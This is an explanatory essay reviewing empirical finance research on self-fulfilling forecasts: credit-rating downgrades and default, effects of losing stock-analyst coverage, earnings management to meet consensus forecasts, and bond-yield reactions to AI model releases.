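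Manso calls the outcome with high ratings and few defaults the soft-rating-agency equilibrium, and the one with low ratings and many defaults the tough equilibrium. In his main numerical example, expected losses from bankruptcy are about 10% of the value of the company's assets in the tough equilibrium and close to zero in the soft one. He therefore argues that an agency should care about a borrower's survival as well as accuracy. Charging borrowers a small fee would give it a reason to do so, although critics usually see such fees as a source of bias. Competition between agencies can make defaults more likely, because only the tough equilibrium remains if a loan's interest rate depends on the lowest available rating.

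The studies of yields support the first link in this loop, that ratings affect borrowing costs. The second link, that higher borrowing costs make default more likely, is an assumption of the model, and the loop also requires this effect to be large. If paying 8% interest instead of 5% had raised the company's risk of default only from 2.5% to 3%, the agency would have stopped at a medium rating.

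### Direct evidence on default

Carvalho, Laux and Pereira (2014), in *Is There a Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Credit Rating Announcements?*, tried to measure the whole effect of a downgrade on default, using company ratings from 1990 to 2011. They estimate that a downgrade from investment to speculative grade raises a company's chance of default within a year by at least 3 percentage points, and that a downgrade within speculative grade to a highly speculative rating raises it by at least 12 points.

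They began with a model that predicted defaults from public facts such as debt, profits and share price volatility. Given one company that defaulted and one that did not, the model ranked the defaulter as riskier about 94% of the time. Adding recent downgrades improved the predictions. They then matched downgraded companies with similar ones that had kept their ratings, and finally used a model designed to allow for the agencies' reasons for downgrading.

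All three methods gave similar answers, but rating agencies, like auditors, have private information that could explain both the downgrade and the default, as Carvalho and colleagues acknowledge. They also cite a finding that public information predicts at most about 78% of ratings correctly, which leaves plenty of room for private information to influence ratings.

Repeated downgrades are also ambiguous evidence. Dichev and Piotroski, whom Carvalho and colleagues cite, found that almost a quarter of downgraded companies were downgraded again within 12 months. Manso's feedback loop would produce this pattern, but so would an agency that was slow to acknowledge how weak a company already was.

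Single cases show the mechanism more clearly. General American Life Insurance had sold short-term debt that investors could redeem at seven days' notice. After a downgrade in 1999, they did so, and the company ran out of cash and defaulted. Because the contract let investors demand their money within days of the downgrade, it is hard to argue that the downgrade played no part in the default. In 2001, Enron also had to repay debts ahead of schedule because of rating triggers, and Jorion and colleagues concluded that these had "contributed to the fast demise of the company". But Enron had hidden large debts, so it might well have failed a little later without the triggers. Moody's has acknowledged that its ratings "can potentially become self-fulfilling forecasts".

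The strongest statistical evidence is about individual borrowers rather than companies. Public Citizen's *Study finds credit score changes affect default rate* summarises research by Amiyatosh Purnanandam and Alexander Wirth on an online lending marketplace. A regulatory change in March 2020 gave some borrowers higher credit scores than others with similar risk. A score one standard deviation higher reduced defaults over the following year by 76%, which would turn a 10% default rate into 2.4%. The timing is a reason for caution, because the pandemic was beginning and many Americans were about to receive financial relief. The comparison is sound only if that relief helped both groups equally. The result also may not apply to large companies, which have more ways than a household to replace a loan they can't get.

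### Why higher borrowing costs are not enough

The good evidence on yields, even combined with Manso's model, is not enough to conclude that downgrades cause defaults. If a company's existing bonds pay fixed interest, a rise in their yield means the company pays more only when it next borrows, unless a trigger in one of its contracts takes effect sooner.

The extra cost may also be too small to matter. A company that earns $100 million a year before interest can easily pay the extra $2 million that one notch made in the DBRS study. The same $2 million could push a company into default if it had only $1 million left after paying its lenders, but few investment-grade companies are in that position.

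Companies also respond to downgrades in ways that can make default less likely. The companies rated at their countries' ceilings cut investment sharply, which saves cash, and Almeida and colleagues cite earlier evidence that companies reduce their debt after a downgrade. A downgrade, like an auditor's warning, could therefore be self-defeating. Upgrades might make default more likely. The towns whose ratings Moody's raised in 2010 borrowed and spent more, which helped their economies at the time but left them with more debt to repay.

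Comparing defaults among downgraded companies with and without rating triggers would not reliably test Manso's model, because companies choose their contracts. *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025) notes that companies that accept loans tied to their ratings may have favourable inside information about their prospects, or may be too optimistic. Manso also cites evidence that agencies are reluctant to downgrade borrowers with triggers. If so, those they do downgrade would be unusually weak, and more of them would default even if the triggers had no effect.

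The sovereign ceiling avoids this problem, but it applies to a country's safest companies. If 2% of the 73 companies would normally default within a year, researchers would expect one or two defaults. Doubling the risk would produce about three, a difference that could easily be due to chance. To detect an effect on default, they would need a rule change that altered the ratings of hundreds of companies already close to failure.

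## What happens when a firm loses an analyst

Stock analysts publish earnings forecasts as well as recommendations. A company can lose an analyst for reasons unrelated to its prospects. For example, when two brokerages merge and each has an analyst covering the same oil company, the merged brokerage usually keeps only one. Researchers can compare companies that lose an analyst this way with similar companies that do not.

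Ordinary departures would be misleading evidence of how losing an analyst affects a company. François Derrien explains in research@hec's *Financial analysts* that a company may invest less after losing an analyst, but the analyst may have left because the company was going to invest less. Analysts also tend to drop a company when they expect bad news, since a "sell" rating would annoy its managers.

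### Building the comparison

*Competition and Bias* (Hong and Kacperczyk, 2010) searched 32,600 mergers of financial institutions and found 15 between brokerages that had covered at least two of the same stocks. When Paine Webber bought Kidder Peabody at the end of 1994, the two firms both covered 234 stocks. Together they employed 101 analysts before the merger, and the combined firm had 57 afterwards.

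The affected stocks are those that both brokerages had covered. Hong and Kacperczyk sorted the other stocks into thirds by market value, then split each group into thirds by the ratio of book value to market value, again by past returns, and finally by number of analysts. They compared each affected stock with the average of whichever of the resulting 81 groups it resembled. They used the year before the merger and the year after, because a shorter window would miss analysts who rarely publish and a longer one would include more unrelated events.

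The affected stocks lost an average of 1.02 analysts relative to their comparison groups. Hong and Kacperczyk plotted the gap between affected and comparison stocks over several years and found it stable until the merger. That makes a gradual divergence unlikely, but it doesn't rule out something else that affected only one group in the year of the merger.

Kelly and Ljungqvist (2012), in *Testing Asymmetric-Information Asset Pricing Models*, studied share prices after stocks lost analyst coverage. In a 2009 draft, they describe 43 US brokerages that closed their research departments between 2000 and early 2008, ending coverage of a stock 4,429 times. Brokerages gave clients research for free and paid for it with income from trading and investment banking, but that income had fallen. George K. Baum, one of the 43, said the division it was closing had made no money for two years.

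Kelly and Ljungqvist also tested whether the closures signaled bad news about the companies. After ordinary departures, companies' earnings fell short of earlier forecasts. After closures there was no shortfall on average, but the 95% confidence interval includes a shortfall as large as the one after ordinary departures. The brokerages' own finances are therefore better evidence than this test that the closures had little to do with the companies the brokerages covered.

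### More optimistic forecasts and lower share prices

Hong and Kacperczyk defined bias as forecast earnings per share minus actual earnings per share, as a percentage of the previous year's share price. It averaged about 2.8%, so forecasts for a $100 share were about $2.80 too high. Losing one analyst raised the bias by 0.13 percentage points (95% interval −0.01 to 0.27), or 13 cents on a $100 share. The effect was largest for stocks that few analysts covered. The intervals below come from the published standard errors.

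| Analysts covering the stock beforehand | Rise in bias (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or fewer | 0.78 | 0.07 to 1.49 |
| 6–20 | 0.17 | −0.05 to 0.39 |
| More than 20 | 0.03 | −0.22 to 0.28 |

Hong and Kacperczyk attribute the rise in bias to reduced competition. Companies like optimistic forecasts and can reward analysts who supply them, but many analysts are harder to influence than a few, and one independent analyst can embarrass the rest. Hong and Kacperczyk think Meredith Whitney did this with her report on Citigroup. Bias also rose by 0.11 points among analysts at brokerages that had not merged, so merged brokerages dismissing their pessimists does not fully explain the result.

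Actual earnings, which the analysts were forecasting, did not noticeably change. The estimate is a fall of 0.02 points, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.08. This is some evidence that the extra optimism was not self-fulfilling. But a fall of 0.12 points would account for most of the rise in bias, even if analysts had not become more optimistic.

Share prices fell by an average of 0.45% to 1.12% on the day a brokerage announced its closure, depending on how Kelly and Ljungqvist estimated the normal return. Prices had not recovered a month later. The proposed reason is that small investors relied on the free research and, without it, are at a greater disadvantage against professionals, so they will hold the shares only at a lower price. Consistent with this, large institutions increased their holdings from 61.2% to 62.1% of the shares.

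The 0.45% figure, which compares each company with others in its industry, seems the safest. If a brokerage that mainly covered technology companies closed on a bad day for technology shares, the other measures would count some of the fall as an effect of the closure. But the industry measure could be too low if losing an analyst also hurts a company's competitors.

A second sample came from the attacks of September 11, 2001, which killed nearly 30 analysts at two brokerages and ended coverage of a stock in 356 cases. The brokerages did not choose when this coverage ended. Prices fell by 0.77% and 0.87% on two of the measures, but the fall on the day was not significant relative to the same industry. That comparison matters because the attacks hurt some industries much more than others.

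### Less investment but more patents

Derrien and Kecskés (2013), in *The Real Effects of Financial Shocks*, found that companies that lost an analyst through a brokerage merger or closure cut investment by 1.9% of total assets and financing by 2.0%, compared with similar companies. For a company with $1 billion in assets, that is $19 million less investment. Spending on equipment, research and acquisitions all fell, according to research@hec.

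Ambrus Kecskés explains in Virginia Tech's *Investing* (2013) that investors who know less about a company demand a higher return, which makes new projects less profitable. The effects of losing an analyst were larger for companies that were small, short of funding or followed by few analysts.

This seems unlikely to explain such a large fall in investment at a typical company. If a company pays its shareholders the same amount every year and they require a return of 8%, a 1% fall in the share price raises the required return only to about 8.08%. Few projects would be worthwhile at 8% but not at 8.08%.

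Some companies may have lost their investment bank as well as an analyst. ABN Amro and George K. Baum closed their research departments together with businesses that helped companies raise money. Clients of those businesses might have raised and invested less even if no analyst had ever covered them. Researchers could test this by leaving out companies that had used the closed brokerage as their investment bank.

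*The dark side of analyst coverage* (He and Tian, 2013) found that companies with more analysts produced fewer patents, and that those patents had less impact. Jie He told the University of Georgia that companies losing analysts through brokerage mergers later produced more patents than similar companies, and that their patents were cited more often. He and Tian attribute this to analysts' pressure on managers to meet short-term goals.

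Both findings could be right, because a company can invest less and still get more patents, which measure part of what its investment produces. Suppose a company gets one patent for every $10 million it spends on improving existing products and four for every $10 million it spends on new ideas. If it spends $90 million on existing products and $10 million on new ideas, it gets 13 patents. If it loses an analyst and then spends $60 million on existing products and $30 million on new ideas, it gets 18 patents while spending $10 million less in total.

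Patents are also public documents, so a company with fewer analysts to explain its research might patent inventions it would otherwise have kept secret. The number of patents would then rise without any increase in innovation. Differences between large and small companies are a less likely explanation, since both the fall in investment and the rise in patents were strongest among small companies with few analysts.

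Later work in China found the opposite effect on innovation. *Analyst Coverage and Corporate Innovation* (Wang, Liu and Luo, 2025) reports that companies that lost analysts through mergers and closures produced fewer and worse innovations. Wang, Liu and Luo also read the analysts' reports and found that the decline came from losing analysts who had written about innovation. Analysts may protect a long research project by explaining it to investors, but may discourage it if they write only about the next quarter's earnings.

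### One forecaster fewer or a different forecast

These studies estimate the effect of having one more or one fewer forecaster, not the effect of any particular forecast. Suppose five analysts forecast that a company will earn $2.00, $2.10, $2.20, $2.30 and $2.40 per share. The average forecast, $2.20, rises to $2.25 if the most pessimistic analyst leaves and falls to $2.15 if the most optimistic one does. Across many companies these changes could cancel out, so a researcher who only counted analysts might find no effect even if every company responded strongly to the average forecast.

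Shore (2023) avoids this problem by measuring how optimistic each analyst usually is. Brokerage mergers change the mix of optimists and pessimists covering a company, and Shore uses that change as an instrument for the average forecast. Companies' reported earnings moved one-for-one with the average forecast. This is hard to reconcile with Hong and Kacperczyk's results, because bias would not have risen if earnings had risen as much as forecasts. Timing may explain part of the difference, since Hong and Kacperczyk used each analyst's forecast closest to the merger, which could have been made many months before the company reported its earnings.

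Besides forecasting, analysts read accounts, question managers and write reports that bring a company to investors' attention. *Do Analysts Matter for Governance?* (Chen, Harford and Lin, 2014) found that after companies lost an analyst, their chief executives received more excess pay and their managers were more likely to make bad acquisitions and manipulate reported earnings. Losing the analyst could have had these effects even if nobody had read the earnings forecasts. Degeorge, Derrien and colleagues (2013) found that companies moved their policies away from the departed analyst's preferences, which suggests that managers had been trying to please that analyst.

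Other people may also replace some of the lost research. At least 28 of Kidder Peabody's 51 analysts moved to other brokerages, where they could have kept covering the same companies. Chen, Kelly and Wu, in *Sophisticated Investors and Market Efficiency*, found that hedge funds gathered more information about a stock after a brokerage closure. The estimates therefore measure the effect of losing an analyst after investors and brokerages have adjusted, which is probably smaller than the effect would be if nobody replaced the research.

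The closure studies provide almost no evidence about what happens when a company loses all its forecasts. Stocks in the sample had an average of 10.6 analysts beforehand, so investors could usually still read other forecasts. Only seven stocks lost their only analyst.

### A few events used many times

Thousands of stocks lost an analyst in a small number of events. Six mergers account for almost nine tenths of the affected stocks in Hong and Kacperczyk's list, and three mergers in the last three months of 2000 account for about a third. The same quarter accounts for 22% of the lost coverage in Kelly and Ljungqvist's sample. Technology shares were collapsing then, and the collapse may have affected companies that several large brokerages followed differently from the rest.

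Matching reduces this problem but worked poorly for the most widely followed stocks, which still had far more analysts than their comparison groups. Average bias rose after 12 of the 15 mergers, which is more reassuring. If mergers had no effect and each was equally likely to precede a rise or a fall, 12 or more rises would occur only about 2% of the time.

Choosing the wrong events can also spoil a study. Kelly and Ljungqvist left out Lehman Brothers, which failed in 2008, because Barclays took over its entire US research department. Counting Lehman as a closure would wrongly record hundreds of analysts as lost in the middle of a financial crisis, when they had kept their jobs.

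Econometricians have since found a fault in the common practice of combining events from different years in a single regression. The regression may use companies that lost an analyst earlier as the comparison for companies that lose one later. In the invented example below, both companies would have invested 10% of their assets every year if they had kept their analysts. Losing one reduces investment by 1 percentage point in the first year and 3 percentage points in the second.

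| | 2001 | 2002 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A, loses an analyst in 2001 | 9% | 7% | −2 points |
| Company B, loses an analyst in 2002 | 10% | 9% | −1 point |

Using A as the comparison for B gives −1 − (−2) = +1, so losing an analyst appears to increase investment. A stacked design avoids this error by building a separate dataset for each event, using only unaffected companies for comparison, and then combining the results. Wang and colleagues used this design in China. The older studies that matched companies separately for each event are less prone to the error than a single large regression, but their comparison groups must still exclude companies that recently lost an analyst in another event. Kelly and Ljungqvist excluded companies that lost one in the quarter before or after the event being studied.

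Researchers have also reused these events to study many other outcomes. *Analyst Coverage and Corporate Environmental Policies* uses 35 brokerage exits to study pollution, and Chen, Chiu and Shevlin (2018) study tax planning. Adhikari (2016), in *Causal Effect of Analyst Following on Corporate Social Responsibility*, finds that companies with more analysts behave less responsibly. If losing an analyst affected nothing and researchers tested 20 unrelated outcomes, they would still have a 64% chance of finding at least one significant result at the 5% level.

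Each new finding also makes the earlier ones harder to interpret. If losing an analyst changes a company's investment, its acquisitions and its chief executive's pay, any of these could explain a change in its patents. Researchers can guard against chance findings by setting a stricter threshold, such as a p-value below 0.0025 when they test 20 outcomes. But to set it, they would need to know how many outcomes other people had already tested with the same mergers and closures, including unpublished ones.

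## Firms that act to meet earnings forecasts

Managers can respond to an earnings forecast more directly than investors can, because they help determine the earnings. They can usually see the consensus (the average or median of analysts' forecasts of earnings per share) before the quarter ends, so if the company is about to fall short, they may still have time to act.

Suppose a company with 100 million shares is on track to earn 98 cents per share, and analysts' consensus forecast is $1.00. Ignoring tax, it needs another $2 million of profit. It could lower its estimate of unpaid customer bills by $2 million or postpone $2 million of research. Either way, it reports $1.00 and the forecast comes true. The accounting choice leaves the business as it was, though the company will have to record the $2 million loss later if the customers don't pay. Postponing the research changes what the company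 does and may leave it with fewer products in a few years.

*Earnings Management to Exceed Thresholds* (Degeorge, Patel and Zeckhauser, 1999) uses "misreporting" for adjusting the reported figures, although accounting rules often allow it, and "direct management" for changing how the firm operates. Direct management includes delaying maintenance and cutting prices to bring sales forward.

Many executives admit that they act to meet earnings targets. For *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005) surveyed and interviewed more than 400 executives, and 78% admitted to sacrificing long-term value to smooth earnings. According to *Survey Finds Profit Pressure Is Leading to Poor Decisions*, about 80% said they would cut research, advertising or maintenance to meet an earnings target, and more than half would delay a profitable project. They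 preferred these measures to using accounting choices. But the survey took place in late 2003, soon after a new law had tightened US accounting standards, so executives may have found it easier to admit to cutting research than to adjusting the accounts.

### Counting companies on either side of the forecast

Researchers usually can't watch managers make these decisions, so they look for signs of them in reported earnings. In the bunching test, they subtract the consensus forecast from each company's earnings per share and count how many companies fall at each one-cent difference. If managers act to meet the forecast, too few companies should fall just below zero and too many at zero or just above it.

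The counts below are invented. The expected counts come from a smooth curve that the researcher fits to companies further from zero.

| Earnings minus forecast | Expected companies | Actual companies | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 cents | 600 | 600 | 0 |
| −2 cents | 800 | 740 | −60 |
| −1 cent | 1,000 | 790 | −210 |
| 0 | 1,100 | 1,310 | +210 |
| +1 cent | 1,000 | 1,060 | +60 |
| +2 cents | 800 | 800 | 0 |

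The researcher would estimate that 270 (15%) of the 1,800 companies that would otherwise have missed the forecast by one or two cents acted to meet or just beat it. She could not tell which companies they were, because 2,100 of the 2,370 that met the forecast or beat it by a cent would have done so anyway.

The estimate depends heavily on the curve. If only 900 companies would have missed by one cent, the shortfall is 170 companies instead of 270. The test also doesn't count companies that cut spending and still fell short. And some of the extra companies at zero may have lowered their reported profit to get there, since Degeorge and colleagues point out that managers in a good year may hold back profit to make the next year's targets easier to meet.

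Burgstahler and Dichev (1997), in *Earnings management to avoid earnings decreases and losses*, found unusually few companies with small losses and unusually many with small profits. They found the same pattern around the previous year's earnings, but did not study forecasts. Degeorge and colleagues added analysts' forecasts, using quarterly results from 5,387 companies between 1974 and 1996. Their test statistic for a jump in the number of companies at the forecast was 5.63, and a value above 2 is already hard to attribute to chance. But the forecast mattered less than the other two targets, since the jump appeared only among companies that had also made a profit and matched the previous year's earnings.

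Durtschi and Easton (2005), in *Earnings Management?*, objected that researchers' own methods can produce these gaps. For example, companies report earnings per share to the nearest cent, and many researchers divide the figures by the share price to make companies comparable. A one-cent miss then becomes 0.1% for a $10 share and 0.02% for a $50 share, but an exact hit is zero at any share price. The division therefore spreads out the near misses and leaves the exact hits piled up at zero. Degeorge and colleagues had noticed this problem and counted in cents, so scaling cannot explain their result.

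Another problem is sample selection. Suppose 1,000 companies make a one-cent loss and 1,000 make a one-cent profit, and analysts follow 45% of the first group and 60% of the second. A database that includes only companies with analysts will contain 450 small losses and 600 small profits, even if no manager acted to change earnings.

That example concerns the line between profit and loss. A more relevant objection for gaps around the forecast is that analysts may be too optimistic about some companies. In Degeorge and colleagues' data, the median company met its forecast exactly, but average earnings were about 5 cents below the forecast because some companies fell far short. If troubled companies tend to miss by a lot, small misses may be rare for that reason alone.

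In a second paper with the same main title, Durtschi and Easton (2009) argued that researchers need evidence beyond the shape of the distribution. Burgstahler and Chuk (2014) continued the dispute, and Terry (2023), in *The Macro Impact of Short-Termism*, cites later studies in which the gap remained after changes in scaling and in the age of the forecast. The gap is therefore probably real, but a histogram can't show what managers did to produce it.

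### Buybacks that raise earnings per share

A company can buy back some of its shares to raise its earnings per share without earning more. Almeida, Fos and Kronlund (2016), in *The real effects of share repurchases*, studied what companies give up to do this.

In one example, a company with a billion shares is heading for earnings of $2.99 per share when the forecast is $3.00. It spends $600 million, or 1% of its market value, to buy 10 million shares at $60 each. The lost interest on that cash lowers its total earnings by about $5 million, but it now divides them among 990 million shares and reports $3.01 per share.

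Almeida and colleagues calculated what each company would have earned per share without a buyback, using US data from 1988 to 2010. They then used a regression discontinuity design to compare companies that would have just missed the forecast with companies that would have just met it. They had to exclude buybacks because reported earnings would have grouped companies that bought shares to reach the forecast with those that would have met it anyway.

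The chance of a buyback large enough to add at least a cent was under 1.5% for companies just above the cutoff and around 3.5% for those just below it. Almeida and colleagues compared each company's average employment and spending over the four quarters before the buyback quarter with the averages over the four quarters after it. Companies that would have just missed the forecast reduced employment by about 5% of the sample average, capital spending by 10% and research spending by 3%, relative to companies that would have met it anyway.

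The design assumes that nothing else changes abruptly at the cutoff. The two groups' similar investment and employment beforehand support this. The differences were also weak or absent among companies that were short of funds, which had less ability to use buybacks, and among those that did not mention earnings per share in the documents they send to shareholders before votes, which had less reason to. If a one-cent shortfall reduced investment for a reason unrelated to buybacks, these companies should have cut back too.

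I doubt that buybacks explain the whole effect. In one of the estimates, each extra dollar of buybacks went with a fall in capital spending of about 30 cents per quarter, or $1.20 over the four quarters, which is more than the buyback cost even before counting jobs and research. Managers who learn that they are falling short may also freeze spending to protect the next quarter's earnings. This would still be a response to the forecast, but companies could do it without buying any shares.

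It is also unclear how much harm the cuts did. Share prices reacted about the same way whether or not a company used a buyback to reach the forecast, and companies that used one later had a return on assets similar to that of companies that had narrowly beaten the forecast. Some of the projects they gave up may not have been worth much. But in *How Do Short-Term Incentives Affect Long-Term Productivity?*, Almeida, Ersahin and colleagues (2026) used census records of individual plants and found that the incentive to do these buybacks lowered productivity. They attribute this partly to less investment in technology that makes plants more productive.

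### From research budgets to economic growth

Terry tried to estimate how much the pressure to meet forecasts costs the whole economy. He first compared US companies whose annual profits just met the forecast from the start of the year with companies that just missed it. Research spending grew 4.4 percentage points less at the companies that just met it (95% interval 1.4 to 7.5), and they later had fewer new patents. Capital spending did not clearly differ between the two groups. Accounting rules may explain the contrast, because a company must deduct research from its profits immediately but can spread the cost of a machine over several years.

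Terry warns that these differences are not causal estimates. Companies near the forecast partly choose which side they end up on, and those with large research budgets can more easily cut enough to reach it. The comparison also can't show cuts that both groups made. The invented figures below show two economies where research would have grown by 10% everywhere without pressure to meet forecasts.

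| | Growth at companies that just missed | Growth at companies that just met | Gap | Average loss of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the companies that met the forecast cut research | 10% | 6% | 4 points | 2 points |
| Both groups cut research | 7% | 3% | 4 points | 5 points |

The averages are calculated for two groups of equal size. A researcher would find the same 4-point gap in both economies, although the second has lost more than twice as much research growth.

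Terry built a model of the economy to estimate the total loss from the gap. In the model, managers like research more than is good for shareholders, so boards restrain them by cutting their pay if profits fall short of the forecast. Managers know some things about their profits that analysts don't, and can reduce research or adjust the accounts to avoid a miss. Terry chose the model's parameters so that it roughly reproduced 12 statistics from real companies, including the ratio of companies that just met their forecasts to those that just missed (1.8 in the data and 2.0 in the model).

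He then removed the penalty for missing a forecast. Companies lost about 1.3% of their value because managers spent more on research than was best for shareholders. But the economy's annual growth rate rose by 0.047 percentage points, because other companies also benefit from new ideas. The faster growth would raise output by about 0.25% over five years.

The data support the claim that research grows less at companies that just meet their forecasts. The estimate of how much research all companies would do without the pressure comes from the model, as does the link from research to growth. The estimated growth effect changes considerably with the model. It falls to 0.02 points when a broader measure of spending replaces research, and it was 0.1 points in Terry's 2017 draft of *The Macro Impact of Short-Termism*. Analysts in the model still publish forecasts after the penalty for missing them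 is removed, so the result measures the effect of punishing managers who miss a forecast, not the effect of publishing one.

Shore's study of brokerage mergers found that earnings moved one-for-one with forecasts. Shore also used a different model to estimate what would happen without analysts, and in that model average earnings per share rose by 0.62 standard deviations. This estimate is closer to the effect of publication, but it is very large and relies on the model's assumption that managers damage their companies whenever they bring earnings forward.

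### When the forecast moves instead

Companies can also meet a forecast by persuading analysts to lower it. Managers give analysts guidance, and hinting at weak results may harm the company less than cutting research. Suppose two companies would each earn $1.00 per share if they ignored a forecast of $1.03.

| | First forecast | Final forecast | Reported earnings | Influence on earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
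| Company A cuts research | $1.03 | $1.03 | $1.03 | +3 cents |
| Company B talks analysts down | $1.03 | $1.00 | $1.00 | 0 |

Both companies exactly meet the final forecast, so a bunching test based on that forecast can't distinguish them, even though only Company A's forecast was self-fulfilling. Degeorge and colleagues cite a 1997 *Fortune* story in which Bill Gates and Microsoft's finance chief gave analysts a bleak account of the company's future, then congratulated each other on lowering expectations.

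Forecasts may also anticipate what managers will do. Burgstahler and Eames (2003), in *Earnings Management to Avoid Losses and Earnings Decreases*, found that analysts expect companies to manage earnings to avoid small losses. An analyst who thinks a company will really lose a cent per share may therefore forecast that it will report a profit of one cent. If it does, the analyst has correctly predicted the managers' behaviour but may not have influenced it.

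Using an older forecast can reduce the problem of guidance. Terry found bunching around forecasts from the start of the year, which managers could not have lowered with later hints. But managers may have given guidance before those forecasts, and a company that beats an early forecast may have been aiming for a newer one.

Shore's method deals with guidance more directly, because brokerage mergers change the average forecast regardless of what managers have told analysts. Earnings rose after forecasts rose and fell after forecasts fell. A bonus for reaching the forecast would explain the rise in earnings better than the fall, since a company that can already beat a lower forecast has less reason to reduce its earnings.

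Companies responded entirely through accruals, which are accounting adjustments for income and costs not yet recorded. Shore found only mixed evidence that companies changed their research spending. This fits poorly with what executives told Graham and colleagues, and with Terry's results. The studies may be measuring different companies, since Shore's estimate covers companies at any distance from their forecasts, while those about to miss by a cent or two are the most tempted to cut research.

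## Market reactions to AI forecasts and model releases

AI forecasts seldom give managers a number to reach by a certain date, as earnings forecasts do, so researchers have mostly looked for the effects of AI news in market prices. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines what happened to US government bonds when AI companies released new models. A release may change investors' expectations, but it is not a forecast. In February 2026, the financial newsletter Citrini Research published an imagined account of an economic crisis caused by AI, which is much closer to a forecast. Software and payment shares fell the next day, but this is a single case, and there was plenty of other news that day.

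### Bond yields around model releases

The July 2026 version of Andrews and Farboodi's paper covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. They studied government bonds because the bonds' payments don't depend on AI companies' profits. Investors have less reason to save if they expect AI to make them much richer, or if they fear it will kill them before the bond pays out. Either belief should make them less willing to lend, which would raise yields.

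Yields fell instead, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and were still lower about 30 trading days (six weeks) after the release. Yields on inflation-protected bonds showed a similar pattern.

Much of the fall came before the release, starting 10 to 15 trading days ahead. Some outsiders see models early, and METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, received a version of GPT-4.5 seven days before the public did. Access that late can't explain a fall that began two or three weeks ahead, unless rumours had spread even earlier. The fall may also have had another cause that happened to come before many releases.

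The releases were close together, which makes it harder to find ordinary days for comparison. Sixteen of the 30 dates were in 2025, and if each window runs from 30 trading days before a release to 30 after it, the average trading day falls in about two windows. Andrews and Farboodi use a regression that adds up the effects of all the releases whose windows include a given day. This works if every release has the same effect, which is unlikely to be exactly true.

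### Could the fall be chance?

Andrews and Farboodi first used a permutation test to estimate how often chance would produce such a fall. They drew 5,000 sets of random dates, each with the same number of dates per year as the real releases, and repeated the calculation for each set. If 100 of the 5,000 sets had produced a larger fall, for example, the probability would be 2%, or 4% after doubling to allow for equally unusual rises.

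The permutation test assumes that release dates are random within each year. But AI companies may hurry to answer a rival's release, so the real dates could cluster more than random ones would. Andrews and Farboodi therefore also used a time-shift test, which keeps the gaps between releases and slides the whole series of yields forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. This test instead assumes that daily changes in yields follow the same statistical pattern throughout. It needs a long stretch of later data, so it leaves out the last eight dates.

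They then used forecasts from Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events, to sort the releases into two groups. The median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier around the time of 17 releases and later around the time of the other 13. The table gives the p-values, corrected for the number of different bonds they tested.

| Releases | Permutation, 15 days either side | Permutation, 30 days | Time shift, 15 days | Time shift, 30 days |
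|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| Forecast moved earlier | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| Forecast moved later | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The evidence for all releases together is only moderate. Doubling the smaller p-value to account for testing two window lengths gives 0.078 for the permutation test and 0.16 for the time-shift test. The evidence is stronger for releases after which forecasters expected general AI sooner, with doubled p-values of 0.014 and 0.06, respectively.

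To test the link with the forecasts more directly, Andrews and Farboodi ranked the releases by how far the forecast moved and again by how far yields moved, then compared the two rankings. Over the shorter window, the correlation for ten-year bonds was 0.50 (1 would mean identical rankings), and the corrected p-value for all the bonds was 0.003. Over the longer window, the relationship was weak (p = 0.441).

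The result kept the same direction when Andrews and Farboodi dropped any three release dates, although dropping some combinations made it statistically insignificant. This check matters because GPT-4 and Claude 1 came out on March 14, 2023, four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, and the collapse could also have moved markets around that date.

### Forecasts that only classify the news

Andrews and Farboodi are trying to measure the effect of model releases on bond yields, and the Metaculus forecasts help show what kind of news each release was. Their results don't measure the influence of the forecasts themselves. An impressive model could lead forecasters to expect general AI sooner and also lead investors to buy bonds, so yields would fall when forecasts moved earlier even if no investor had ever visited Metaculus.

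The forecasts are also an imprecise measure of whether a release was good or bad news. If an earlier date for general AI lowers yields, a later date should raise them, but yields did not rise around the 13 releases that seemed disappointing. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that those releases may not have been bad news overall. On another Metaculus question, whether AI would match humans before 2040, the probability fell around only one of the 13 and rose around three. But most of that evidence comes from 2022 and 2023, because the probability was above 95% from late 2023 and had little room to rise.

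### What investors might have come to believe

In a simplified version of the theory behind the study, investors' beliefs affect interest rates like this:

real interest rate = impatience + 2 × expected growth + yearly chance of an extreme outcome

Andrews and Farboodi estimate that interest rates fall by 0.098 percentage points around the average AI model release. Investors may have lowered their forecast of annual growth by 0.049 points, or they may have lowered the yearly chance they assign to an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. An extreme outcome is one in which money no longer matters, either because everyone is dead or because everyone has all they want. The growth figure is the fall in rates divided by 2, which is an assumption about how quickly extra money becomes less valuable to people as they get richer.

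The changes look too large when multiplied by 30 releases. Investors who expected 2% growth in 2022 would now expect about 0.5%. If the chance of an extreme outcome had changed instead, it would have fallen by 2.93 percentage points. Investors must then have initially put that chance at 2.93% or more per year, which is at least about 26% over a decade, unless news between releases kept raising their estimate.

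Other explanations are consistent with investors expecting faster growth. Caleb Maresca suggests that AI may shift wealth towards shareholders. People who own few shares, or who fear for their wages, would then expect to become poorer and want safe bonds. Ricardo Caballero argues that wealthy households save much of what they gain from AI, which also increases demand for bonds. Howard Kung and colleagues suggest that growth from AI would raise tax revenue and make US government debt safer. The evidence for this idea is weak, since the price of insurance against a US default barely changed around the releases.

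Falling yields could therefore mean that investors expect either faster or slower growth. They are some evidence that investors respond to AI progress, but poor evidence of which AI forecast investors believe.

### Open models and AI-exposed shares

Andrews and Farboodi's sample contains almost no open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) added them, covering 23 open and 24 closed models in total. Yields on 30-year government bonds fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points around closed releases but rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points around open ones. For all releases combined, the change was close to zero.

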